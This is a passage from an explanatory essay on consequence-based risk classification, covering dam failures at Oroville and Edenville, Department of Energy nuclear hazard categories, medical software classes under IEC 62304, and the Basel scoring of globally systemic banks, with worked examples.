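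The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the incident, lists regular inspections of the dam by its owner, the state regulator and FERC, outside reviews about every five years, and failure-mode studies in 2004, 2009 and 2014. Much of the evidence had been available for decades. The chute cracked above its drains almost immediately after construction, and a 1969 inspection report described the large flows from those drains as "mystifying". Inspectors came to regard both as normal. Workers repaired the chute five times between 1977 and 2013, but the repairs did not last.

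Geologists had also recorded deeply weathered rock on the hillside below the emergency spillway before construction. When outside groups questioned the spillway in the 2000s, the owner, the California Department of Water Resources, replied in a memo that the bedrock would not erode, but the drilling records attached to the memo indicated that it could. The Independent Forensic Team found no sign that FERC, which received the memo, had noticed the contradiction. The water that did the damage in 2017 was about 1.6 feet deep at the crest, and the flow was less than 4 percent of what the spillway was supposed to handle.

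The 2014 study came closest to preventing the incident. Its team essentially identified the failure that later began in the main chute, but ruled it out. They believed the rock was sound, and they asked only whether the damage could spread far enough to release the whole reservoir. They concluded that it could not, and may have been right, but their question left out a failure that would force a city to evacuate without releasing the whole reservoir.

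A probability estimate would not have been enough at Oroville, because a team that believed the rock was sound would have put a low number in the event tree. Inspectors had visited the dam for decades because of its high hazard class, but the class did not ensure that they read the old drilling records. The Independent Forensic Team concluded that more frequent physical inspections would probably not have uncovered the problem. It recommended thorough reviews of a dam's original design, construction and performance, by people who do not rely on earlier reviews.

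The investigation led several agencies to change their methods. FERC's *After Action Panel Report* (2018) examined the inspections and failure-mode studies at Oroville and recommended improvements to the five-yearly reviews. FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) followed a longer study, begun in early 2017, of its rules for independent inspections. The California Department of Water Resources' *Oroville Risk Analysis Fact Sheet* describes a federally required risk analysis of the dam, which an independent team carried out between 2018 and 2020. The Bureau of Reclamation now also looks for "incidents", such as a wrecked spillway, that would cause great disruption or expense without releasing the reservoir. It compares them on a separate grid of likelihood and economic loss.

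### Edenville, 2020: a weakness that nobody fixed

Regulators had known for many years that the spillways at Edenville Dam, a high hazard dam in Michigan, were too small for the flood that FERC required it to withstand. FERC pressed the owner to enlarge them and finally revoked the dam's hydropower licence in 2018, which ended its authority over the dam and left the state responsible. The spillways were still too small when heavy rain filled the lake in May 2020. The dam failed on 19 May, and the flood destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, but nobody died.

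The hazard class had correctly indicated that a failure would endanger lives. It also requires emergency planning, which may have helped the evacuation succeed. But it could not make the owner pay for new spillways. An urgency class could not have done so either, since everyone involved already knew that the dam needed work. Rankings help an owner or agency with money decide where to spend it. At Edenville, a private owner did not do the work, and the regulator's strongest penalty ended the regulator's own authority over the dam.

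The dam also failed in an unexpected way. A forensic team concluded in 2022 that part of the earth embankment collapsed before the water reached the top. Loose, wet sand inside it had suddenly lost its strength, a process called static liquefaction. Larger spillways would have kept the lake lower and might have prevented this. But an event tree that covered only overtopping would have missed this kind of failure, so its estimate of the yearly chance of failure would have been too low.

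### How far engineers trust the numbers

The agencies that use these estimates acknowledge their weaknesses. In 2011 the Bureau of Reclamation called them "little more than index values". Its 2022 guidelines cite the Oroville investigators' objection that the method relies too heavily on "inherently fallible" engineering judgment. They also cite other research cautioning that cognitive biases can skew the results.

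The Bureau of Reclamation replies that the estimates do not need to be precise. Its teams judge simple physical events, and the results are only one part of the safety case. An error of a factor of two or three will seldom change the decision. In the example of the invented dams, the city dam's true chance of failure would have to be more than seven times the estimate to put that dam further above the guideline than the hamlet dam. Without any estimates, the owner might rank the dams by deaths alone and leave the hamlet dam until last, although it is about 300 times as likely to fail.

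But errors in an event tree can multiply. Four of the five steps at the hamlet dam rest on judgment. If the team is too optimistic by a factor of two at each of them, the true chance of failure is 16 times the estimate, or 1 in 125 a year instead of 1 in 2,000. A team that shares one mistaken belief, as the reviewers at Oroville did about the rock, could easily err in the same direction at every step. Dams are also hard to compare if the teams assessing them judge differently. The Bureau accepts that complete consistency is impossible, so it does not set priorities by the numbers alone.

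The reply is strongest when dams differ widely in their probability of failure and one organisation has assessed them all by the same method. A rough estimate can then separate a dam that is probably in trouble from one that is probably not, which the hazard class cannot do. The estimate is much weaker evidence that a particular dam is safe enough.

Some engineers used to suspect that owners wanted risk estimates to justify cheaper repairs. FERC calls this a serious misunderstanding, since an estimate can just as easily show that a dam needs more work than the standards require. The Bureau of Reclamation nevertheless forbids its designers from using a low risk estimate to leave out a standard safety feature merely to save money, even if the dam would still be below the line on the chart.

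## Nuclear sites and medical software: classifying as if failure were certain

Once a dam has failed, little can limit the damage except a warning to the people downstream, and FEMA does not let engineers count that warning when they classify the dam. Nuclear buildings and medical devices have many more safeguards, such as filters that trap radioactive dust, sprinklers, alarms and valves that shut off a drug. If none of these count, the class depends on the unmitigated consequence, which is the harm that would follow if no safety controls worked. The US Department of Energy comes close to this approach for its nuclear buildings. Under the international standard for medical software, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, but they can count safeguards outside the software. Only hardware safeguards counted until a 2015 amendment added other kinds.

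### The Department of Energy's hazard categories

Contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's laboratories, weapons plants and waste stores, and they must follow its nuclear safety rule, Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 830.3 defines a hazard as a source of danger that could cause illness, injury, death or damage, "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios or consequence mitigation". Two rooms holding the same material therefore present the same hazard, even if only one has sprinklers.

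The rule has three categories, and the numbering runs from the worst downwards:

| Category | Harm an accident could do | Typical facility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant harm outside the site | Reactors of 20 megawatts or more, and others that senior officials designate |
| 2 | Significant harm on the site, beyond the immediate area | Smaller reactors, and buildings with enough material to need on-site emergency planning |
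| 3 | Significant harm only close by | Laboratories and low-level waste handling |
| Below 3 | Less than this | Buildings with small amounts of radioactive material |

A contractor must prepare a "safety basis" for any facility in the three categories. This is a documented analysis of what could go wrong, plus the controls that keep the facility safe. The analysis can be simpler for category 3. Facilities below category 3 need no safety basis, but radiation protection rules still apply.

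Part 830 tells contractors to categorise facilities in a way "consistent with" the Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization and Accident Analysis Techniques for Compliance with DOE Order 5480.23* (1992). Under that standard, the process "does not consider potential risk". The analyst assumes an "unmitigated release", ignoring ventilation and fire suppression, but may consider the material's quantity, form and location and what could scatter it. A block of metal, for instance, disperses less easily than a powder.

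The current version, the Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018), also warns analysts not to dismiss a physically possible operating accident merely because its estimated chance is below one in a million a year. They may leave out an accident that physical laws rule out, or one that would need a long series of unlikely human errors with no motive behind them, but they cannot call an accident impossible on the grounds that a safety feature would prevent it. As with dams, analysts still have to judge what is realistic, but they don't have to estimate a yearly chance of failure.

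### From an inventory to a category

For most buildings, the first step is to compare the amount of radioactive material inside with a table of thresholds. The category 2 threshold is the amount whose release would give someone just under 300 metres away a radiation dose of 1 rem. The category 3 threshold is the amount whose release would give someone 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem, twice the usual yearly limit for radiation workers.

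The 1992 standard derives the category 2 threshold by working backwards from the dose. Leaving out a term for radiation from the passing cloud, which is small for most materials, the calculation is:

threshold in curies = 1 rem ÷ (fraction released × dilution in air × breathing rate × dose per curie inhaled)

A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The Department of Energy assumed that an accident would release all of a gas, half of a highly volatile or combustible substance such as phosphorus, 1 percent of a semi-volatile one such as caesium, and 0.1 percent of most other solids, powders and liquids. If an accident could release 1 percent of a building's plutonium rather than 0.1 percent, the threshold would be ten times lower.

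These assumptions are less severe than the worst accident imaginable. The department acknowledged that some accidents with powders and liquids release far more than 0.1 percent, but thought it unlikely that one event would affect everything in a building. It also rejected the near-still air that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator of civilian nuclear sites, had assumed in similar calculations, partly because most of the department's sites have distant boundaries. Even when a calculation leaves out safeguards, someone has to choose which accident and weather to assume.

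Most buildings hold several radioactive materials, each below its own threshold. The analyst therefore divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the fractions. If the sum is 1 or more, the building is in that category. Take an invented workshop that holds 1 curie of plutonium-239, 20 curies of caesium-137 and 10 curies of strontium-90:

| Material | Curies held | Category 3 threshold | Fraction | Category 2 threshold | Fraction |
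|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 1 | 2.38 | 0.42 | 67.6 | 0.015 |
| Caesium-137 | 20 | 61.9 | 0.32 | 20,800 | 0.001 |
| Strontium-90 | 10 | 26.5 | 0.38 | 50,700 | 0.0002 |
| Sum | | | 1.12 | | 0.016 |

The workshop is in category 3, although none of the three materials alone would put it there. The contractor has to use the largest inventory the building will hold at any time, so a half-empty store on inspection day does not lower the category.

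Plutonium and some kinds of uranium need a separate check, because enough of either in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. The 1992 standard puts the minimum for plutonium-239 in solution at 450 grams, or about 28 curies, and the workshop has only about 16 grams. The chain-reaction limit usually decides the category because it is well below the 67.6 curies in the table. A building above it goes into category 2 unless the contractor can show that the material's quantity, form and arrangement make a chain reaction impossible. The contractor may rely on limits on what enters the building, but not on engineered or administrative controls inside it.

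### Splitting a site and adjusting the result

A contractor can treat parts of a site as separate "segments" if an accident in one would not involve the material in another. For a quick first categorisation, the segments must be physically separate and share no ventilation system or process piping, and a fire in one must not be able to bring down the other. Segments inside a single building need a formal analysis.

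If the contractor moved the workshop's plutonium to a separate building, the sums would be 0.42 and 0.70. Both buildings would fall below category 3 and need no safety basis, although the site would hold as much material as before. Classifying the buildings separately is sound for a fire that can reach only one of them. It is less sound for an earthquake that wrecks both, because the standard lets the analyst ignore how two clouds from the same outside event would combine. FEMA is stricter with dam engineers, who must consider the combined damage when one dam's failure would help cause another's.

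The contractor may also leave some material out of the sum. This includes radioactive sources in sealed capsules that have passed specified tests, material in certified "Type B" shipping containers, and ordinary products such as smoke detectors. The department therefore does count some safeguards, since it accepts capsules and containers. It requires records showing that a capsule still meets the test standard, and procedures for dealing with leaks.

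After a fuller hazard analysis, the contractor can adjust the thresholds themselves. The Department of Energy gives the example of phosphorus-32. The table assumes a form that burns easily and releases half its material, which gives a category 3 threshold of about 12 curies. In a watery solution, the release might be only 1 percent:

12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 600 curies

A laboratory could then keep 50 times as much before it reached category 3, provided the contractor had also checked the dose to someone standing near the material, which does not depend on how much escapes. The adjustment is based on a property of the material, so it would still be valid if every alarm and fan in the laboratory failed. It can also lower the limit, when an accident could release more than the table assumes. The department itself has to approve any classification below category 3.

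### A dispute over the thresholds

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that advises the Department of Energy, recommended in February 2020 that Part 830 require a single version of the standard. The department had read the words "consistent with" as permission to use later documents that kept the same method. In its final rule that October, *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), the department dropped a proposal to refer to successor versions and said it would make future changes through rulemaking.

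The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) then compared the three documents in use: the 1992 standard, the 2018 version, and a directive from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The directive had much higher category 2 thresholds for several common materials:

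| Material | 2018 standard (curies) | NNSA directive (curies) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 258,000 | 781,000 | +203% |
| Uranium-235 | 954 | 2,620 | +175% |
| Plutonium-238 | 73.7 | 176 | +139% |
| Plutonium-239 | 67.6 | 162 | +140% |

A building with 100 curies of plutonium-239 and no possibility of a chain reaction would be in category 2 under the 2018 standard and in category 3 under the directive. The categories differ because some chemical forms of a material do more harm than others when inhaled. The thresholds in the two standards are based on the most harmful form, while the directive's are based on a default meant for cases when the form is unknown. The Board objected that the department knows what it stores, including uranium oxides for which the default understates the dose. Department staff replied that contractors could adjust the directive's thresholds, but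 the Board pointed out that the instructions cover adjustments only for the fraction released.

The Board also found that the two newer documents had dropped a limit on the dose to single organs when setting the category 3 thresholds. This matters for plutonium, which does particular harm to bone. The category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 rose from 0.52 curies in the 1992 standard to 2.38 in the 2018 standard, although newer data on radiation doses also affected the figures.

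The most serious gap may be at the bottom of the scale, where a building placed below category 3 at the first step gets no final categorisation. If the contractor got that result by leaving out sealed capsules, nobody may ever check whether they would survive a fire in the building. At Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico, new information raised doubts about facilities that contractors had placed below category 3. The Board reported that unclear guidance delayed the resolution of both cases.

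In its reply, the Department of Energy (2023) agreed to write one updated standard into Part 830. It saw no evidence of systemic or immediate safety problems, and it did not plan to make existing facilities redo their categories unless the facilities changed significantly. Progress has been slow. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026), updated in February, still listed the latest issues as October 2020 for Part 830 and January 2019 for the standard. The rule itself seems secure. The department's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a proposal to put expiry dates on many regulations, leaves out Part 830 because the government's scheme of financial protection for nuclear accidents relies on it.

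The two sides disagreed about how much harm a given amount of plutonium would do, and hardly discussed the yearly chance of an accident. So a regulator that doesn't use probabilities can still face technical disputes that decide which buildings get close oversight. These disputes are easier to settle, though, because scientists can measure how lungs absorb uranium oxide without waiting for an accident.

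### Medical software: a failure probability of 1

Manufacturers of medical devices can rarely count the dangerous material in a product, but they can ask what would happen to a patient if its software went wrong. IEC 62304, a 2006 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses the answer to decide how carefully they must develop the software. It has three classes:

- Class A: no injury or damage to health is possible.
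- Class B: an injury is possible, but not a serious one.
- Class C: death or serious injury is possible.

For every class of software, manufacturers must plan the work, write down requirements, control changes and deal with reported problems. Class B adds duties such as documenting the software's architecture and testing how its parts work together. Class C also requires a detailed design for each software unit. Until the manufacturer assigns a class, the software counts as class C.

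When setting the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail (a probability of 1). This rule applies only to classification. The manufacturer must also follow ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and weigh both the probability and the severity of harm when deciding whether a risk needs further reduction. As with dams, the assessment that sets the level of care is separate from the one that determines what to fix.

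The standard classifies software by the severity of a failure because, according to its explanatory notes, there is no agreed statistical method for estimating how likely software is to fail. Engineers can test a thousand pumps or valves to see how long they take to wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design or code, and every copy contains the same mistakes. A mistake causes a failure whenever a device meets the conditions that trigger it, which may happen every day in one hospital and never in another.

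Testing can give some evidence. If software fails at random at a constant rate, and testers see no failures, they need a test about three times as long as the average time between failures that they want to demonstrate:

hours of testing for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ (failure rate per hour)

To show that dangerous failures occur less than once in 10,000 hours, testers would need about 30,000 hours without one. A hundred devices running continuously could log those hours in under two weeks. But the result holds only if the test resembles real use, and a hospital may use a drug, a setting or a sequence of keystrokes that the testers never tried. Any change to the code also weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

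The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no apparent justification. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had some of the same software errors, but it had independent hardware that stopped the beam. The manufacturer left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The case supports assuming that software will fail, and also giving manufacturers some credit for safeguards outside the software, since those had protected patients on the older machine.

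### What the 2015 amendment changed

The 2006 text already gave limited credit for safeguards, but only for those in hardware. If such a safeguard reduced the risk of death or serious injury to an acceptable level, the manufacturer could lower the software's class from C to B. A similar reduction in the risk of lesser injuries could lower it from B to A.

An amendment in 2015 changed the order of the steps. The manufacturer still assumes that the software fails, but then considers how likely the failure is to hurt somebody and every safeguard outside the software, whether hardware, a separate software system or a medical procedure. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is in class A, even if the possible harm is death. If the risk is unacceptable, the class is B or C, depending on how severe the harm could be. Safeguards inside the software still don't count, because the manufacturer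 assumes they have failed too.

A hypothetical pump delivers a strong painkiller into a vein. If its software runs the motor too fast, the overdose could stop the patient's breathing. Without safeguards outside the software, it is in class C under both versions.

Suppose that the manufacturer adds a separate electrical circuit that cuts the power when the flow is too high. The circuit fails to act once in 10,000 times, and half of the overdoses that get past it would cause serious harm:

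chance of serious harm if the software fails = 1 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The 1 stands for the software failure. If the manufacturer considers the result acceptable under its ISO 14971 criteria, the software is in class A under the amended standard, whereas under the 2006 text it could normally be reduced only to class B.

Suppose instead the pump has no such circuit, and the manufacturer relies on a nurse who checks it hourly and would miss one overdose in five. The chance of serious harm becomes 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. No manufacturer could reasonably accept that, so the software stays in class C.

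| Safeguard | Class under the 2006 text | Class after the 2015 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | C |
| Dose check in the pump's own software | C | C |
| Hourly check by a nurse | C, because only hardware counts | C, because the remaining risk is too high |
| Separate cut-off circuit | B | A |

The amendment rewards a manufacturer for building a good independent barrier, which probably does more for patients than more documentation of the software. But it also makes the class depend on probability again. The pump moves from the strictest class to the least strict because of the 1 in 10,000 figure for the circuit and a limit on acceptable risk that the manufacturer largely sets. Engineers can at least test a simple circuit thousands of times, but an estimate of how often busy nurses notice an alarm is much less reliable.

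Under the standard, software that serves as a safeguard takes its class from the harm it is there to prevent, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a strict classification just by moving the safeguard into separate software. If the manufacturer replaced the circuit with a second computer, the pump's main software might drop to class A, but the second computer's software would be in class C and would have to meet the strictest requirements.

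National standards bodies rejected a draft of the second edition in 2021, and the committee restarted the work with publication planned for 2026. One proposal was to replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. Because regulators usually allow a long changeover, most manufacturers in 2026 still follow the 2006 text as amended in 2015.

Aircraft makers also set software levels by severity. DO-178C, the guidance that American and European aviation authorities accept, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A requires developers to meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none. Meeting these objectives does not establish how often the software will fail. Authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating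 that for software by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Companion guidance lets designers assign a lower level to some components if independent ones back them up, so safeguards can affect the classification here too.

### Which safeguards should count

The main argument for ignoring safeguards when assigning a class is that the class often determines whether anyone has to maintain them. If sprinklers could move a nuclear building below category 3, the contractor would no longer need a safety basis, the document that commits it to maintaining the sprinklers. The building would then be exempt because of equipment that nobody had to inspect. FEMA refuses to count evacuation plans because of a similar concern.

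Ignoring every safeguard also has drawbacks. An owner who has spent heavily on protection gets the same class as one who has spent nothing, and the top class can become as crowded as it is for dams. Owners lose a reason to choose the most reliable protections, such as keeping less material on site or separating it so that one fire cannot reach it all. These protections reduce the harm an accident could do, even when the power fails or an operator makes a mistake. A consequence tier can take them into account without becoming a measure of probability.

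Barriers such as capsules and cut-off circuits are harder to classify, because they limit harm only if they hold. Under the medical standard, a barrier counts only if it is independent of the thing that fails. The same test would matter for AI companies deciding whether safeguards count towards a capability threshold, since a refusal trained into a model is part of the model. But independence is not enough, because two programs written by the same team can share a mistake, and a sealed capsule can corrode.

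The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board proposed a sensible order of steps for classifying nuclear facilities. Contractors would first count all the radioactive material, including any in sealed capsules and shipping containers. They could then exclude the material in those containers, which might lower the facility's category, but only after showing that the containers would hold in every accident scenario.

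## Global banks: scoring the damage a failure would do

Supervisors classify the world's largest banks by the damage their failure would do. Nobody can map that damage in advance as an engineer maps a flood, because it spreads through loans, contracts and loss of confidence. Supervisors therefore measure features that should make a failure more damaging, such as a bank's size and its share of the world's payments, and combine them into a score. The score determines how much extra capital the bank must have. Capital is the money that shareholders have put into the bank or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

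In the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments rescued several large banks because they feared the damage if the banks failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, then devised a way to identify "global systemically important banks" (G-SIBs). The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has published a list of them every year since 2011.

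### Impact rather than likelihood

The Basel Committee's current standard, *Global systemically important banks*, bases a bank's importance on "the impact that a bank's failure can have on the global financial system" and the wider economy, "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". Supervisors may override a bank's score in exceptional cases, but they must consider "the impact of the bank's distress/failure and not the probability of distress/failure". Without that limit, a supervisor could argue that a well-run bank belongs in a lower tier.

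Supervisors also must not consider how well a country could wind up a failing bank. The Department of Energy similarly ignores sprinklers when it categorises a nuclear building. A national supervisor who doubts that a bank has a credible plan for its own failure can still demand more capital, but does so separately from the classification.

Some banks asked for indicators that reflected how risky their assets were. The Basel Committee refused, according to *Global systemically important banks* (2011), its cover note to the original rules. Impact was still hard to separate from likelihood. An early draft counted a bank's reliance on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from markets rather than depositors. Some members wanted to keep this indicator because it captured both the bank's own vulnerability and the danger to others. The committee tentatively decided to replace it with the amount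 of securities the bank had issued, which is among today's indicators.

The damage a bank's failure would do can also make that failure more likely, which doesn't happen with dams. If lenders expect the government to rescue a bank because its failure would be so damaging, they have less reason to watch what it does with their money, so the bank can take more risk.

### Five categories and thirteen indicators

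The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent:

| Category | Indicators and their weights in the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad (10%), liabilities abroad (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms (6.67%), liabilities to them (6.67%), securities outstanding (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
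| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives (6.67%), Level 3 assets (6.67%), securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67%) |

Substitutability concerns how hard it would be for customers to find another bank to do the same work. Assets under custody are securities a bank holds for others. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree on privately. Level 3 assets have no market price, so the bank has to value them with its own models. Complex banks score higher because they take longer and cost more to wind up.

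Each indicator is a share of a total. Supervisors divide the bank's amount by the combined amount for a sample of banks, then multiply by 10,000:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's exposures therefore scores 300 points for size. The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. The committee prefers this method to the available statistical models of financial crises because it covers more aspects of a bank and is simpler and more robust.

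A score of 130 or more normally makes a bank a G-SIB. The committee sorts banks above that point into "buckets" 100 points wide. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily. The latest list came out on 25 November 2026 and has 29 banks, according to Yicai's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
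|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | 5: Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The committee keeps the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. If a bank entered it, the committee would add a higher one.

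The membership did not change in 2026, but BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down. Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that the French bank's surcharge rises to 2 percent and the Japanese bank's falls to 1 percent. Unlike a dam owner, who usually cannot move the village downstream, a bank can reduce the damage its failure would do by selling a business or cutting its derivatives. The committee wants banks to do this, and publishes the sample totals so that they can calculate how a change would affect their scores.

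### A bank worked through

Harbour Bank is an invented bank with risk-weighted assets of €500 billion and these shares of the sample totals:

| Category | Harbour Bank's shares | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Exposures 2.0% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 3.0%, liabilities 2.4% | 270 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets 1.8%, liabilities 2.1%, securities 1.5% | 180 |
| Substitutability | Custody 4.2%, payments 3.6%, underwriting 2.4%, trading volume 3.0% | 350 |
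| Complexity | Derivatives 2.4%, Level 3 assets 1.2%, trading and available-for-sale securities 1.5% | 170 |

In four of the categories, the score is the simple average of the indicators. In substitutability, custody and payments count twice as much as the other two. The total score is the average of the five categories:

(200 + 270 + 180 + 350 + 170) ÷ 5 = 234

Harbour Bank is in bucket 2, so it needs extra capital of 1.5 percent of its €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, or €7.5 billion. The score does not depend on how good its loans are or how careful its managers are. Those factors affect its ordinary capital requirement and, through the risk weights, the surcharge in euros.

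### The costlier the failure, the rarer it must be

Suppose society will tolerate an expected loss of at most L a year from any one bank, and that a particular bank's failure would cost C. Its yearly chance of failure, p, then has an upper limit:

p × C ≤ L, so p ≤ L ÷ C

If L, the limit on expected loss, is €1 billion a year, a bank whose failure would cost €50 billion may have a failure chance of up to 2 percent a year, and one whose failure would cost €500 billion may have only 0.2 percent. The sloping part of the Bureau of Reclamation's chart for dams follows the same rule, with L set at 0.001 deaths a year. On this reasoning, a bank's consequence tier determines how reliable it has to be, and regulators can assign the tier without knowing how reliable the bank is now.

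The Basel Committee did not choose L directly. Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021), in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, explain that it takes as its benchmark a "reference bank", the most important bank that is not a G-SIB. They describe this as the largest bank that the authorities would let fail without extraordinary intervention. Each G-SIB should hold enough capital to bring its expected loss down to the reference bank's:

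(G-SIB's chance of failure) × (cost of its failure) = (reference bank's chance) × (cost of its failure)

If a G-SIB's failure would cost twice as much as the reference bank's, its chance of failure has to be half as high.

### Where probability comes back

Supervisors can assign a bank to a bucket without estimating its chance of failure, but to set the bucket's capital requirement, they have to know how far extra capital lowers that chance.

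Jiron and colleagues estimated this from 2,404 annual results of 351 banks with more than $50 billion in assets, between 1990 and 2018. They assumed that a bank fails if it loses more than 2.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets in a year, and that a surcharge raises this limit by the same amount. Losses that large are rare, so they fitted a curve to the worst 7.5 percent of results and used it to estimate the chance of even larger losses. For a surcharge of s percent, the result is:

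yearly chance of failure = 0.075 × (1.42 + 0.167 × s)^−3.57

With no surcharge the chance is 2.15 percent, and with a surcharge of 1 percent it is about 1.45 percent. Suppose the reference bank has no surcharge and its failure would cost €100 billion. L is then 2.15 percent of €100 billion, or €2.15 billion a year, and the formula gives these surcharges:

| Cost of failure | Highest tolerated chance a year (L ÷ C) | Surcharge needed |
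|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | 2.15% | None |
| €150 billion | 1.43% | 1.0% |
| €200 billion | 1.08% | 1.8% |
| €400 billion | 0.54% | 4.0% |

The calculation is less sensitive to errors in probability than it looks. If every bank were twice as likely to fail as the formula suggests, L would also double and the surcharges would not change, because they depend on how quickly extra capital makes failure less likely. However, L is simply the reference bank's expected loss, so nobody has to decide whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

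The data are weakest for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage. The data include no G-SIB failures because governments stepped in first, and the losses recorded in the crisis would have been worse without those rescues.

The formula also requires an estimate of how many times more damaging one bank's failure would be than another's, which the score does not provide. In 2011 the committee described its indicators as proxies that produce a robust ranking. Jiron and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the score relates to actual losses, so a bank with 400 points may be twice as dangerous as one with 200, or ten times as dangerous. The 130-point cutoff is also a matter of judgement, and when they wrote, it had not changed since 2012. Their own method put the reference bank at about 150 points, which would have removed UniCredit, Standard Chartered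 and Toronto Dominion from the list.

The committee's 2011 calculations gave surcharges of roughly 1 to 8 percent. It chose 1 to 2.5 percent, plus 3.5 percent for the empty bucket, explaining that systemic risk was hard to measure and it wanted to be sure the benefits exceeded the costs. A surcharge of 2.5 percent makes failure about 2.5 times less likely, according to the formula of Jiron and colleagues. A bank in bucket 4 has at least 3.3 times the cutoff score. If harm rises in proportion to the score or faster, the surcharge leaves such a bank with a higher expected loss than the reference bank, which the rule was meant to prevent.

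### A cap on the hardest banks to replace

In 2013 the committee found that substitutability affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended. It capped the category at 500 points, so substitutability can add no more than 100 points to a bank's total.

Suppose Harbour Bank buys a custody business, and its share of assets under custody rises from 4.2 to 18.9 percent. Without the cap, its substitutability score would be 840 and its total 332, enough for bucket 3. With the cap, its total is 264 and it stays in bucket 2, which lowers its capital requirement by €2.5 billion. Any further growth in its custody business would add nothing to its substitutability score.

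The cap on substitutability scores helps the banks that customers would find hardest to replace. Jiron and colleagues found that the highest score between 2013 and 2018 was 504 with the cap and would have been 646 without it, above the top of the fifth bucket. *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, an analysis on the news site Risk.net, reports that the cap kept JPMorgan and Citigroup from higher capital requirements, and that JPMorgan had benefited for ten years in a row while the Basel Committee's review stalled.

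In 2018 the committee promised to look for a better measure at its next review so that it could remove the cap. It opened a consultation on the whole method on 16 October 2026.

### Shrinking for the end of the year

Supervisors calculate most of the indicators from a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. Harbour Bank, with 234 points, is five points above the top of bucket 1. If it cut its derivatives by a third in late December, from 2.4 to 1.6 percent of the sample total, its score would fall to about 229. Its surcharge would drop from 1.5 to 1 percent, which would reduce the capital it needs by €2.5 billion. The bank could rebuild its position in January, so for most of the year its failure would do as much damage as before.

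This practice is called window dressing, and there is evidence that banks do it. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation paper, cites a study by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, *The G-SIB framework incentivises window-dressing behaviour*. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the committee found that banks made sizeable adjustments around year-end, particularly in derivatives. In its research, the committee attributes about half of the observed year-end contractions to window dressing by G-SIBs. The rest presumably has other causes, such as quiet markets in late December.

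The obvious remedy is to average a bank's figures over the year. If supervisors averaged four quarter-ends, Harbour Bank's December cut would lower its score by only about one point, and it would stay in bucket 2. To reach bucket 1, it would have to keep its derivatives low for most of the year, and then its failure would do less harm. While the 2024 consultation was open, a commentary quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* said it was "highly likely" that the committee would adopt some kind of averaging. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on the day it opened the wider consultation.

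Jiron and colleagues also suggest removing the sharp steps between buckets. Under their formula the surcharge rises smoothly with the score, and cutting five points would save Harbour Bank about €100 million instead of €2.5 billion. The drawback is that a bank's requirement would change a little every year, while with buckets it can ignore small movements in its score.

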